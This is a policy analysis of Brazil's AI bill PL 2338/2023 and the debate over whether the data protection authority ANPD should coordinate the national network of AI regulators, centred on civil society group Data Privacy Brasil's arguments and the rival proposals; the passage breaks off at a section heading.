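# Data Privacy Brasil's case for the ANPD as coordinator of Brazil's AI regulation

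## The AI bill and the missing coordinator

Brazil's Congress is considering a general law on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023. The bill would create a network of regulators, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), coordinated by one federal body. Politicians, regulators and interest groups have disagreed since 2023 about which body that should be. Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation that works on data protection and digital rights, argued for the ANPD, the federal data protection authority. The Senate also chose the ANPD when it passed the bill in December 2024. Tersandro Vilela reported in BSB Capital that the bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. It was still there in August 2026, so neither the SIA nor the post of coordinator exists in law yet.

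### The ANPD

The ANPD enforces the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, which governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. It was created well before it had a board to run it. The timeline in *Atuação da ANPD* (2024), by the law firm Demarest, starts with a provisional measure of 2018, a presidential act that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress approved the measure in Law 13.853 of 2019. A decree set out the authority's internal structure in August 2020, its first board took office that November, and the LGPD's sanctions became applicable only in August 2021.

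At first the ANPD was part of the Presidency of the Republic. The LGPD described this status as transitional and allowed the executive to turn the authority into a separate entity later. That happened in October 2022, when Law 14.460 made the ANPD a special autarchy, meaning a public body with its own legal personality that stands outside the ministries. According to Demarest, the change secured the authority's autonomy and let it go to court in its own name to defend collective rights. It also strengthened Brazil's claim to offer an adequate level of data protection, since that depends on having an independent authority. (In 2025 the ANPD became an agency, and the A in its name now stands for that.)

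Independence from the government also matters for the AI bill, because the bill covers systems the government buys and runs, and a regulator inside the Presidency would have had to supervise its own superiors.

### Data Privacy Brasil and its ties to the bill

Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a school and joined with a research association in 2023. Bruno Bioni, Mariana Rielli and Rafael Zanatta direct it. It sells courses, certification and consultancy, and does public-interest research. In drafting proposals for the Chamber, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) described a research team drawn from law, political science, communication, international relations, sociology and political economy.

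The organisation is tied to the body it recommended through Bioni, who sits on the National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy (CNPD), a 23-member panel within the ANPD's structure. The seat lets him advise the ANPD but gives him no power over its decisions. In Data Privacy Brasil's *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026* (2024), Bioni says he first joined in August 2021, on the research association's nomination, and won a second term in July 2024 in one of the civil society seats. He also complained in the document that the council had been inoperative since the change of government, partly because only its president could call a meeting.

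The other tie is to the bill itself. In February 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to replace three earlier AI bills with a single draft. *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) lists Bioni among the commission's eighteen members. Another member, Miriam Wimmer, appears as a director of the ANPD in *Notas Taquigráficas* (Senado Federal, 2023), the transcript of a later committee hearing. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was the rapporteur. The commission heard more than seventy experts, received 102 written submissions and asked the Senate's staff for a study of AI regulation in over thirty OECD countries. It delivered its draft in December 2022.

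Data Privacy Brasil has been open about this history. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) says that the organisation took part in drafting the commission's text through Bioni. The organisation then campaigned for the bill. Its December 2023 article, *AI regulation must take into account national context, argues Data Privacy*, called PL 2338/2023 the best proposal then before Congress. So when the organisation argued over who should enforce the law, one of its directors had helped to write the text, and it was supporting a body that he advised. That is a reason to test its arguments closely, though it also means that the people making them knew both the bill and the authority well.

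### An authority without a name

Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023 in early May 2023. The phrase "competent authority" occurs 28 times in its articles. Article 4 defined this authority as the federal body responsible for upholding, implementing and supervising the law across the country, and Article 32 left the executive branch to designate it.

The designation mattered because the bill would have given the competent authority broad powers. The bill sorted AI systems by risk, banning a few uses and putting heavier duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps doctors to diagnose. The authority would have kept the list of high-risk uses up to date, and it could have classed a system as high-risk even if its supplier disagreed. Companies would have reported serious incidents to it. It would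 also have written the rules for algorithmic impact assessments, the studies of possible harm that the bill required for every high-risk system, and published their conclusions in a public database. It could have punished violations by suspending a system or imposing fines of up to R$50 million per violation, capped for companies at 2% of their turnover in Brazil.

PL 2338/2023 gives a great deal of power to a body but does not name it, because the Brazilian Constitution limits who may propose such a law. Under Article 61, only the President may propose laws that create or abolish federal bodies, and the restriction also covers laws that add to the duties of existing ones. Because a senator proposed the bill, the courts could have struck down any part that created a new AI agency or gave the job to the ANPD by name. They could have done so for a defect of initiative even if the President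 had signed the bill. In Data Privacy Brasil's July 2023 article *AI in Brazil*, Paula Guedes, a researcher at the organisation, said the bill was vague about who the authority would be because only the executive can create regulatory bodies or increase their potential expenses.

Article 4 did not require the coordinator to be independent, so a department inside a ministry would have qualified. Congress would have been approving a long list of powers without knowing whether the body receiving them could act against the government's wishes, or had the staff to act at all.

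On 8 December 2025 the President sent Congress a separate bill that would create the SIA and give the ANPD the central role in it. In *Indicação nº 121/2025*, Marques Junior (2025) asked the Brazilian Bar Institute (IAB), a lawyers' association, for a legal opinion on the bill. Because the bill comes from the President, its designation of the ANPD meets the rule on initiative, but it has not become law either.

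### Three ways to divide the work

The question of the name rested on a question of design, which had broadly three answers. For example, a bank might use AI to decide who gets a loan, and a company might use it to sift job applications.

A single AI regulator would write the rules for both, investigate both and fine both. The Central Bank might advise on the bank, but the AI regulator would decide. The advantage is that people would have the same protection whoever used the system, and would know where to complain. In the July 2023 article, Data Privacy Brasil presented a new, specialised authority of this sort as the ideal. Guedes listed what it would need, including legal and technical expertise, broad power to make rules, and financial and administrative independence. The drawback is that it would have to learn banking, medicine, aviation and telecommunications from scratch, when each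 field already has a regulator that knows it.

Leaving AI to separate sectoral regulators avoids that problem. The Central Bank would deal with the bank's credit model, the health agency Anvisa with diagnostic software, and the telecommunications agency Anatel with phone networks. But hiring has no sectoral regulator, so nobody would oversee the company sifting applications. Even where regulators exist, they could interpret the same right differently, such as the right to have a decision explained. In September 2025 the Câmara dos Deputados published slides with a similar proposal. Ministries would regulate fields without an agency, such as labour and culture, once they had built the capacity. The SIA would only harmonise rules and share good practice, and its members would take turns coordinating it for two years at a time.

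A network with a coordinator combines the two. The Central Bank would supervise the bank and write specific rules for credit models, within the coordinator's general rules for every sector. The coordinator would also act as residual regulator, so it would supervise the company sifting job applications, because nobody else does. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion that Data Privacy Brasil commissioned, Juliana Palma (2025) writes that the coordinator's main task is to issue general rules that give the system a minimum of uniformity, and that it regulates fully only in the residual cases. A network is weakest at the border between general and specific rules, where two regulators can each believe that a matter is theirs and somebody has to settle it.

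The 2023 text leaned towards a single regulator. Article 33 made the competent authority the central body for applying the law, and Article 36 gave it the power to impose sanctions. The authority had to consult sectoral regulators before changing the high-risk list, and Article 34 required it to keep a permanent forum with them and coordinate its activities with theirs. The sectoral regulators kept their existing powers but gained few new ones. Fernanda Galera Soler, a professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas, doubted in the July 2023 article that the ANPD could work across so many sectors, and suggested an authority made up of several bodies, including the ANPD.

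### The April 2024 substitute

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee on AI. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, was responsible for writing its report and could propose a new version of the text. He presented one, called a substitute, on 24 April 2024. According to the meeting transcript (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024), Gomes wanted a text of minimum consensus, and the committee's chair promised to leave it open for comment before any vote. Gomes thanked Schertel Mendes and Bioni, among others, for their part in the work.

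His text replaced the bill's single regulator with a network, the SIA, which the competent authority would coordinate. In comments sent to the Senate that May, ANPD (2024) quoted the main provisions and called the model hybrid, because agencies such as Anatel and the Central Bank would use their own powers under a cross-sector coordinator. The coordinator would issue binding general rules in collaboration with the other regulators, and would have to give a non-binding opinion whenever one of them drafted its own rules. It would have full power to regulate and punish only in activities with neither a sectoral regulator nor an accredited self-regulatory body.

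In the 2023 text, the competent authority decided which AI counted as high-risk after consulting the sectoral regulator. The substitute gave that decision to the SIA as a whole. The coordinator had to ensure that the law was applied consistently, especially where fundamental rights were at stake, while the sectoral regulators settled the technical details for their own markets and could make exceptions to the high-risk list.

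Business groups had pressed for this kind of change. Zanatta and Rielli wrote that companies in several industries wanted sectoral regulation to keep power from concentrating in a new state agency. They date the end of the centralised model to mid-2024, but the provisions the ANPD quoted show that Gomes had already dropped it in April. According to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*, Gomes said he wanted to spare the sector the bureaucracy of a centralising agency.

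The substitute, like the original bill, left the executive to designate the coordinator. But Gomes's definition now required technical, decision-making and financial autonomy, which an ordinary ministry department could hardly claim. The ANPD asked the Senate to also require that the body be free of hierarchical subordination and that its directors serve fixed terms they could not easily lose. It argued that the coordinator would have to regulate the public sector too. That was a fair point, and the requirements also suited a special autarchy like the ANPD. The coordinator remained unnamed for eight more weeks, until the committee published a consolidated draft on 18 June that named the ANPD as coordinator, as DataGuidance's *Brazil* recorded.

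## Why Data Privacy Brasil wanted the ANPD

In July 2023, Data Privacy Brasil still thought a new, specialised AI authority would be ideal. Its earliest known text supporting the ANPD as coordinator dates from December 2024, almost six months after the Senate committee wrote the ANPD into the bill.

In 2023 Data Privacy Brasil argued that Brazil needed a general AI law and a network of regulators to apply it. In December 2024 it endorsed the ANPD as head of that network, as part of a bill it wanted the Senate to pass. A full argument for giving the network a head came only in 2025, in Palma's legal opinion. The organisation spent much less effort explaining why the head should be the ANPD in particular, so readers have to piece that part together from remarks its staff made for other purposes.

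### The case for a network, 2022–2023

Data Privacy Brasil joined the debate early. In May 2022, the Senate's commission of jurists held a hearing on how to enforce an AI law. Zanatta was on the panel that discussed a possible regulator (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

Bioni gave some of the best reasons for trusting the ANPD with AI at a webinar the ANPD held on 6 July 2023. His colleagues Mendonça and Rielli reported his remarks in *Insights into Brazil’s AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law*. Bioni thought that near-apocalyptic talk about AI led people to underrate the regulatory tools they already had. In his view, regulators had learned from their successes and mistakes in data protection how to oversee something that keeps changing and appears in every sector.

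The tools also overlap. The LGPD provides for data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation studies the risks of how it handles personal data. The AI bill would add algorithmic impact assessments, and Bioni expected work on one to inform the other. He thought this was why data protection authorities around the world had led enforcement against AI systems where there were no AI laws.

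All of this could support the case for the ANPD as coordinator, but Bioni himself concluded that AI needs more collective, networked governance.

Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) developed the idea of a network in *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*. They argued that sectoral rules are not enough because AI causes harm across sectors. A general law would give every sector the same foundations, and sectoral regulators would adapt its rules to their own fields.

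Bioni and colleagues also worried about capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They blamed the 2008 financial crisis partly on enforcement by captured regulators. They proposed more public scrutiny, modelled on Brazil's environmental councils, where civil society representatives help make the rules. At this stage Data Privacy Brasil cared more about how regulators would work than about which one would lead.

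### Endorsing the ANPD, 2024

The ANPD itself asked to coordinate AI regulation in May 2024, and the Senate committee's draft of 18 June gave it that role. Two weeks later the ANPD suspended a new privacy policy that let Meta train AI on its users' posts. Congresso em Foco reported that Miriam Wimmer, one of the ANPD's directors, said in the press interview about that decision that the ANPD could oversee AI because the subject is so close to data protection.

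Data Privacy Brasil said less on the subject. That July, Bioni published his programme for a second term on the CNPD, the ANPD's advisory council. He wanted a national data protection policy, more open council meetings and a more racially diverse membership, but he proposed nothing on coordinating AI regulation.

On 3 December Data Privacy Brasil issued a public note, *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), in support of Gomes's final report. The organisation regretted that the text had weakened workers' rights. It also opposed deleting the chapter on copyright, exempting more stages of AI development from impact assessments, and dropping a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention, all of which industry wanted. The note is evidence that Data Privacy Brasil wanted the bill as a whole, but it does not mention the ANPD or discuss which body should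 be the coordinator.

Zanatta and Rielli did discuss the coordinator a few days later, between the committee's vote on 5 December and the vote of the full Senate on 10 December. They explained that the ANPD would manage relations among the regulators, represent Brazil in international AI bodies and set the procedures for algorithmic impact assessments. The main merit they saw in the design was that it used capacities Brazil already had, while the European Union had centralised enforcement in an AI Office. (The contrast is overdrawn, because national authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act.)

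Data Privacy Brasil also warned against amendments that would stop the competent authority from intervening, because the SIA could then lose its power to regulate and supervise. By December 2024, the organisation was defending the coordinator's powers as well as accepting the ANPD as coordinator.

Zanatta and Rielli did not explain why they no longer called for the new, specialised authority that the organisation had preferred in 2023. The reason was probably political. The committee had settled on a network led by the ANPD, with support from banks and industry as well as digital rights groups, and reopening the question could have lost the bill its majority. Zanatta and Rielli called the committee's consensus very positive and urged both houses to pass the text without setbacks.

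### Palma's argument for a coordinator

Data Privacy Brasil commissioned its legal opinion in 2025, after the Senate had voted on the AI bill. In its questions to Palma, it already described the ANPD as the coordinator and asked how the ANPD should share power with the sectoral authorities. Palma therefore argues for having a coordinator and takes the choice of the ANPD from the bill.

Palma began by rejecting a "super agency", a single body that would regulate every use of AI. Companies and public bodies use AI to monitor dams, analyse medical tests and manage motorway traffic. She considered it impossible for one authority to have the technical knowledge or budget to regulate all of these well. Sectoral regulators are also closer to their markets, so they can follow rapid changes in the technology that a central body would notice late. A single agency would also run a considerable risk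 of regulatory capture.

But Palma did not think the sectoral regulators could manage on their own. She argued that a network works well only if a dedicated authority gets its members to act together. Without one, the gaps and conflicting rules of a purely sectoral system would return.

Businesses had a related worry about duplicate rules. In February 2025 the software industry association ABES (2025) published a business forum's list of priorities, which included avoiding overlap in AI regulation among the sectoral bodies, the ANPD and other branches of the state.

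Palma had a generalist coordinator in mind. It would have no hierarchical authority over the other regulators and would go into the details of a particular field only in exceptional cases.

She argues persuasively that AI regulation needs a central authority, but she goes too far in treating the case against a super agency as beyond dispute. Companies use personal data in as many ways as they use AI, yet Brazil has a single data protection authority. A specialised AI agency could hire engineers and doctors, or borrow them from other regulators. Her point is better read as saying that any central authority, including the ANPD, needs the sectoral regulators' help.

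The argument that a network resists capture is even weaker. Lobbyists would have to win over several bodies instead of one, but each sectoral regulator can also grow too close to its industry. The coordinator's general rules would still be a single target for lobbyists, and companies would need to persuade only the coordinator in activities that have no sectoral regulator.

### From a coordinator to the ANPD

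Palma's reasoning would equally support creating a new coordinator. Choosing the ANPD also requires believing that an existing body is better than a new one, that data protection is good preparation for coordinating AI regulation, and that the ANPD can do the work.

The practical reason to prefer an existing body is that a new agency needs a law, a budget, directors and staff before it can investigate anyone. This can take years, and the ANPD itself could not impose sanctions until about three years after the measure that created it. The ANPD has no constitutional advantage over a new agency, however, because the Constitution limits who may propose the law needed for either option.

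Bioni's 2023 remarks are relevant to the link with data protection. The ANPD enforces a single law, the LGPD, across the whole economy and government, and that law already requires it to coordinate with sectoral regulators. In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments to the Senate, the ANPD described itself as a body created to protect a right that extends across public and private life.

Experience across sectors is not unique to the ANPD, though. In one of its questions to Palma, Data Privacy Brasil itself named competition, consumer protection and the environment as other fields in which regulation cuts across sectors, so the competition authority could claim much the same experience.

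The overlap in tools applies more specifically to the ANPD. A company that screens job applicants with AI would often have to complete a data protection assessment under the LGPD and an algorithmic one under the AI bill. Zanatta and Rielli noted that companies could prepare the two together when that was useful. If the ANPD set the procedure for both, the company would have one set of instructions, and the people reading the results would already know how such a system uses personal data.

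It is harder to say whether the ANPD can coordinate AI regulation, since critics can point to its limited expertise, its size and its ties to the government.

### AI that uses no personal data

The first of these objections is that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, and most AI applications don't involve any. It appears in one line of the slides that the Câmara dos Deputados published in September 2025.

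Many AI applications may need no personal data, such as programs that spot cracks in steel or forecast rain. But the bill puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, which are mostly about people. Zanatta and Rielli listed twelve kinds of high-risk use in the Senate text, and ten usually involve information about individuals, for example when an organisation admits students, hires workers, grants benefits or diagnoses patients. The clearest exceptions are self-driving vehicles and the control of infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks.

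AI also turns more information into personal data. At a Senado Federal session on data protection in August 2026, Gomes described systems that can estimate a person's health, finances and future behaviour from a few clicks (*108ª Sessão Especial*, 2026). A regulator that considered only the data people knowingly provided would miss most of these inferences.

The objection still applies in two situations. One is when AI can do harm without using personal data, in a field that has no regulator. For instance, a company might train a model on a novelist's books, and somebody would have to apply the bill's copyright rules.

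The other is AI that uses personal data lawfully but still does harm. A recruitment program might handle every CV as the LGPD requires and still reject far more women than men. To find the fault, the ANPD would need people who can test software for discrimination. At the 2023 webinar, the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer, another member of the CNPD, said that it could be difficult to apply data protection reasoning to AI. Mendonça and Rielli reported that she thought the LGPD's principles would need to be thoroughly extended and reassessed.

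Congress has since extended the ANPD's role beyond data protection. The ECA Digital, a 2025 law on children's safety online, requires technology companies to design their products safely and to prevent excessive or compulsive use by children. According to the ANPD, a 2026 decree under that law lets it set minimum safety requirements and act against manipulative, deceptive or coercive practices. The ANPD must therefore judge how a product affects a child, which is much closer to an AI regulator's work than checking whether a company had permission to collect an address.

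Fabricio da Mota Alves, who chairs the advisory council of the telecommunications agency Anatel, told the August 2026 session that the ANPD might even need a new name and that its next directors must know about AI governance as well as data protection. The objection is weaker now than when Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the ANPD, but only because Congress and the government have since given the agency more duties.

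### A small agency with growing duties

The ANPD went years without a career service of its own. According to Alves, it gained one when it became an agency, along with permission to hold its first public entrance exam. Brazil's federal administration normally recruits permanent staff through such exams, so until then the ANPD had lacked the usual means of building a team of specialists. Its president, Ortunho Junior (2025), said in a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies that it also relied on outsourced workers.

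Converting the ANPD into an agency was meant to help with this. The President issued a provisional measure in September 2025, which became Law 15.352 on 25 February 2026, according to the ANPD. At the Senate session, Ortunho Junior said the agency's staff, structure and budget were growing to a size more proportionate to the duties it had received since September 2025.

Those duties will give the new staff plenty to do even if Congress never passes an AI law. Ortunho Junior listed the ECA Digital, the decree that put the ANPD in charge of it and the measure that made the ANPD an agency, all dated 17 September 2025. In 2026 the government added two decrees under Brazil's main internet law, one on protecting women online.

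The ANPD's record of enforcement is more encouraging. In 2024 it acted against Meta, a very large company, over a practice central to the AI industry. Victor Fernandes, the Justice Ministry's secretary for digital rights, described several later cases at the Senado Federal session. Early in 2026 the ANPD acted with the federal prosecutors and the national consumer protection office against a social network that produced fake nude images of women. It has also taken up the use of biometric data in football stadiums and in state schools, which use it to record attendance. The fake images case is especially relevant because the ANPD had to work with other bodies on a problem that none of them was solely responsible for.

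However, a few prominent cases do not prove that the ANPD could supervise steadily. Its slower work is less impressive. In 2024 Bioni called drafting a national data protection policy the CNPD's main legal task and said that it needed to move forward. In June 2026 his organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, was still proposing one in its *Proposta Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026).

Palma's idea of a generalist coordinator partly answers the problem of size. If sectoral regulators examine credit models and diagnostic software, the ANPD doesn't need its own bankers or doctors. Its work would be to draft general rules and get other regulators to agree on them, which a fairly small team could do.

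But the ANPD would also be the residual regulator, and in fields such as hiring it could not rely on another regulator's inspectors. This work would grow with the number of companies that use AI, and if the ANPD ran out of staff, people in these fields would have no AI regulator at all.

### Independence from the government

The bill covers sensitive government uses of AI such as policing, border control and welfare, so the coordinator has to be able to stand up to ministers. The ANPD was poorly placed to do this at first because it was created inside the Presidency.

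The ANPD had been a separate legal entity for two years when Data Privacy Brasil endorsed it. It has since gained further protection by becoming a regulatory agency. Brazil's general law on such agencies, Law 13.848 of 2019, rules out hierarchical subordination and gives directors fixed terms. In May 2024, the ANPD had asked the Senate to require these guarantees of any coordinator. Fernandes told the Senate that the 2026 law gives the agency autonomy in its decisions, technical independence and a budget to support them. His assurance counts for less than the legal text because he speaks for the government, which the agency has to supervise.

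The ANPD's willingness to look into biometrics in state schools is a good sign, since it means questioning public authorities. But Brazil's states run those schools, so a case against a federal ministry would be a harder test of the ANPD's independence.

The President's bill of December 2025 raises a new difficulty, because it would also set up a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence. In the text that IAB (2026) reproduced, the council would be the highest body for formulating, coordinating and supervising national AI policy. Its members would be the head of the ANPD and the heads of up to five ministries, who could outvote the ANPD five to one.

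The council might not harm the ANPD's independence if it kept to matters such as research funding and national strategy. But the bill lets the executive set up the council by regulation, and supervising AI policy could easily turn into supervising the AI regulator. If ministers used the council to press for softer rules on public services, the ANPD's directors, despite their secure terms and legal autonomy, would still have to resist pressure from the people whose systems they were meant to inspect.

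## The rival proposals and the Senate's choice

When Data Privacy Brasil endorsed the ANPD in December 2024, others had already been arguing for more than a year about who should coordinate AI regulation. The ANPD had asked for the role. Senators, officials and business associations had proposed different options, ranging from a body chosen by the government to no central regulator.

### Leaving the choice to the government

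The original bill and Gomes's substitute of April 2024 both left the executive to designate the coordinator. Senator Marcos Pontes, the vice-chair of the Senate's AI committee, proposed Amendment 1, which would have replaced the whole bill with a text of 22 articles. According to the summary in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for the committee's meeting of 18 June, the federal government would still have chosen the authority, and a new National Council on Artificial Intelligence would have guided and supervised the use of AI in Brazil.

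Pontes had suggested a similar arrangement in October 2023, when he chaired a Senate hearing on AI regulation. Each agency could deal with AI in its own field, while a central body, perhaps a council, would gather the information and make decisions for the country.

The Constitution gave this approach a legal advantage, since a senator's bill could not safely hand new duties to a named federal body. Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of the Casa da Moeda, Brazil's state mint, made a political case for leaving coordination to the government. He told the October hearing that coordination on this scale is a job for Congress and the executive, which have democratic legitimacy, and that regulators should stick to technical questions. (He added that he was a technocrat himself.)

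Ferreira's argument is strongest where the law's aims conflict. He pointed out that a model can discriminate against a group because its training data contains too few people from that group. Fixing this may require additional sensitive data, such as data on race, which the LGPD restricts. Somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for fairness, and there is a good case for an elected politician making that decision.

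But much of a coordinator's work would be applying the law to particular companies and ministries, where political control is a drawback. The April text also set no deadline for the designation, so the law could have taken full effect with no coordinator. The ANPD asked the Senate to give the executive 180 days from the law's publication to designate one.

### A new agency or the existing regulators

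The new agency that Data Privacy Brasil preferred in 2023 would have worked only on AI, while any existing body would have to handle AI alongside its other duties.

Abraão Balbino e Silva, executive superintendent of the telecommunications agency Anatel, argued at the October Senado Federal hearing that this was unrealistic because the state could not create, within a year, a body able to inspect and monitor everything that people feared from AI. He said regulators develop a working culture slowly, by keeping the practices that succeed. Anatel started in the 1990s with landlines and payphones, and it had taken 25 years to learn to deal with mobile phones, broadband and satellites. By that standard the ANPD was hardly mature either, as its first board had taken office less than three years before the hearing.

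Others thought the existing regulators could oversee AI without a central authority. An earlier bill from the Chamber of Deputies, PL 21/2020, would have left regulation to sectoral bodies with technical competence. The Senate committee was considering that bill together with PL 2338/2023.

Ferreira gave the fullest argument for this model. He compared self-driving cars, medical equipment and credit scoring, all of which the bill covered, and said that their risks have little in common. People worry that cars will crash and that credit scores will discriminate. A faulty sensor or an ordinary program can also cause a crash, so the AI may not be the source of the danger. His argument suggests that a transport regulator could examine the whole car, while an AI regulator would be responsible for only part of it.

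He also noted that several companies often contribute to an AI product. One company releases a model, another builds a product on it and a third adapts that product for its customers, and each may answer to a different regulator. He found it hard to see how a central body could avoid duplicating the regulators' work, even if it only coordinated.

Business associations made a milder version of this case in an open letter to Congress, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*. Its 36 signatories included associations of software companies, financial technology firms, health insurers and advertisers. They argued that a central AI regulator with power to make rules and impose sanctions could add bureaucracy and so weaken the protection of rights. The Central Bank already regulated the models that banks use to assess credit risk, and Anvisa regulated software used as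 a medical device. The signatories also wanted Congress to wait for better evidence and commission an impact study before voting on a general law.

However, the associations did not oppose the ANPD. They named it first among the regulators whose expertise Congress should value. They also accepted that somebody had to encourage cooperation, harmonise rules and settle disputes over who was responsible for what. They said existing institutions could do this if Congress and the government strengthened them. The ANPD could have done this work, provided it did not also become a central regulator.

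At a Senado Federal hearing on 2 July 2024, Marcos Ferrari, who heads the telecoms operators' association Conexis, likewise asked for respect for sectoral expertise. But he also worried about unequal treatment of his members, because telecoms companies would have a regulator from the law's first day, while companies in unregulated sectors would not have one yet. For people dealing with the unregulated companies, this weakness of the sectoral model is a reason to have a residual regulator.

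At that hearing, Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian bar association said his greatest fear was a tangle of rules scattered across sectors. The federal audit court, the government's lawyers and the council that oversees the courts were all discussing AI already, and he expected states and towns to start legislating too. Like Bioni, Badaró sits on the ANPD's advisory council, but he argued for a national law and did not call for the ANPD to lead.

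### Anatel and CADE

Balbino e Silva argued for an experienced regulator, which would have favored Anatel. He mentioned that Anatel represents Brazil in the United Nations' technology bodies, and that he had chaired the committee behind a UN resolution on AI. He said Anatel had to change as the digital world changed. He wanted a law that set out principles and empowered existing bodies, which is less than asking for Anatel to coordinate the others.

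Anatel was more explicit about PL 2630, a separate bill on digital platforms. It said in a press release that its president, Carlos Baigorri, had told a seminar at the University of Brasília that the agency had the capacity and maturity to enforce whatever Congress approved. Whether Anatel also wanted to lead the AI network is uncertain. Baigorri's offer isn't evidence that it did, though an agency that offers to regulate social media might well want to regulate AI too.

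Gomes's April text made the competition authority, CADE, a member of the SIA, though it misstated CADE's name. In *Contribuições do CADE* (2024), comments sent to the Senate that May, CADE called the design sophisticated and asked for detailed rules on how it would work with the coordinator. It did not ask to be the coordinator or object to the ANPD having that role.

CADE was concerned about algorithms that set prices. Companies that use them may end up keeping prices high without agreeing to, and a competition authority cannot easily detect this from outside. CADE therefore asked for the power, where it had concrete signs of an offence, to order suppliers of high-risk AI to hand over their training and testing data. Other SIA members would have had to tell CADE immediately about anything relevant to competition law.

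CADE also proposed joint investigations, partly to keep regulators from giving companies contradictory orders. Any regulator involved could request one, and the others would have to agree. Brazil's law on regulatory agencies already requires them to report suspected competition offences to CADE, so CADE was asking to extend an existing arrangement to AI. The proposal is useful evidence about the network model because it came from a cross-sector regulator that was content for another body to coordinate.

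### The ANPD's own bid

The ANPD developed its bid in three documents. The first was a preliminary analysis of the bill, dated 6 July 2023, the day of the webinar at which Bioni spoke. Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) published it as a journal article, *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, which examines where the bill intersects with the LGPD, such as in the rights each gives people. The ANPD later said that this analysis had laid the foundations for a hybrid regulatory system like the one Gomes proposed.

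The second document, a technical note of 17 October 2023, covered the institutions. The ANPD's Miriam Wimmer presented it at the Senate hearing that month. She stressed how much the bill had in common with the LGPD: both provide for explanations and reviews of automated decisions and require organisations to report security incidents. She also pointed to the ANPD's almost three years of dealing with regulators such as Anatel and the Central Bank.

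Wimmer thought it was a mistake to treat centralised and decentralised regulation as opposites. The LGPD leaves other regulators' powers intact but makes the ANPD responsible for applying the law's sanctions and gives it the final word within the public administration on what the law means. The note proposed a similar arrangement for AI. The executive would make policy, including the national AI strategy, and a central regulator would interpret and apply the law. The sectoral regulators would meet in a permanent forum, and an advisory council would let the public take part.

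Wimmer was fairly cautious about the ANPD's role. She said the ANPD saw itself as capable of taking a view across sectors, but that any new duties would depend on strengthening it. It needed the technical independence and the administrative and decision-making autonomy that regulatory agencies and CADE have.

The ANPD was more direct in the third document, the amendments of May 2024. It called itself the most suitable body to lead AI regulation because it protected a constitutional right, data protection, and had technical and regulatory expertise. It asked for a coordinator free of hierarchical subordination, whose directors served fixed terms, but left the choice of body to the executive rather than asking the Senate to name the ANPD in the law. Wimmer had said that the ANPD itself needed stronger guarantees, so the amendments would also have strengthened its own position.

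They would also have given the coordinator much more power than Gomes had given it. Only the coordinator could have imposed the law's sanctions, and its powers over AI would have overridden the related powers of other public bodies. It would have had the final say within the administration on how to interpret the law and fill its gaps. It, rather than the SIA, would also have regulated which systems count as high-risk, though in collaboration with the other members.

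Sectoral regulators would mostly have had a right to be heard, including before the coordinator suspended the AI system of a company they supervised. The ANPD's main argument was legal certainty. It said that people's rights should not change completely from one sector to the next, and that companies should be able to predict how the authorities would interpret the law. It also objected to giving the coordinator "full" powers only where there was no sectoral regulator, because this implied that its powers elsewhere were partial. The ANPD expected endless difficulty in telling the two situations apart.

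Much of this came from the LGPD, as the ANPD acknowledged. The ANPD even copied the rule that exempts public bodies from fines, while still allowing the coordinator to suspend their systems. A familiar model is easier to run, but the amendments would have moved Gomes's hybrid much closer to the central regulator of 2023, with the rule-making and sanctioning powers that the 36 business associations feared. Ferreira's objection also applies to the amendments, because the right to be heard does little for a medical regulator if the coordinator can overrule it on medical AI.

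### The June 2024 draft

The draft of 18 June 2024 named the ANPD as coordinator. Paula Guedes, speaking for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, welcomed the choice at the Senado Federal hearing of 2 July. She praised the combination of an independent coordinator, the sectoral authorities and a council that included civil society.

In his report on the agenda for 18 June, Gomes wrote that the SIA network would strengthen the sectoral authorities' powers and harmonise them with those of the central authority. He did not explain in the report's analysis why that authority should be the ANPD. He may have written the analysis before he settled that question. In it, he also defended keeping credit scoring on the list of high-risk uses, but Guedes complained that the text published that day had removed it.

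The report also did not address the constitutional limit on who may propose such a law. Gomes found the bills formally valid because Congress may legislate on information technology, but that does not settle whether a senator's bill could name the ANPD.

The June report's definition of the coordinator met only some of the ANPD's requests. In April, the coordinator could have been any federal body with technical, decision-making and financial autonomy. As the ANPD had recommended, the June report required an *entidade*, a term that Brazilian law reserves for bodies with their own legal personality, which rules out a ministry department. But the definition no longer mentioned financial autonomy, and it did not include fixed terms for directors.

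The definition also did not protect the coordinator from hierarchical subordination to the government, so the coordinator did not gain the protection from ministers that the ANPD had sought. The reference to hierarchical subordination appeared instead in the definition of the SIA, to make clear that its members would not be subordinate to one another. This gave the sectoral regulators explicit protection from the coordinator.

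In the same report, Gomes accepted the general principles in Pontes's alternative text, but not its plan for a council and for an authority that the government would choose. (The President's 2025 bill again included a council.) He rejected another amendment, by the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, that would have stopped the authority from updating the lists of banned and high-risk systems. Gomes argued that new uses of AI appear too quickly for Congress to keep the lists current.

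### Who influenced the choice

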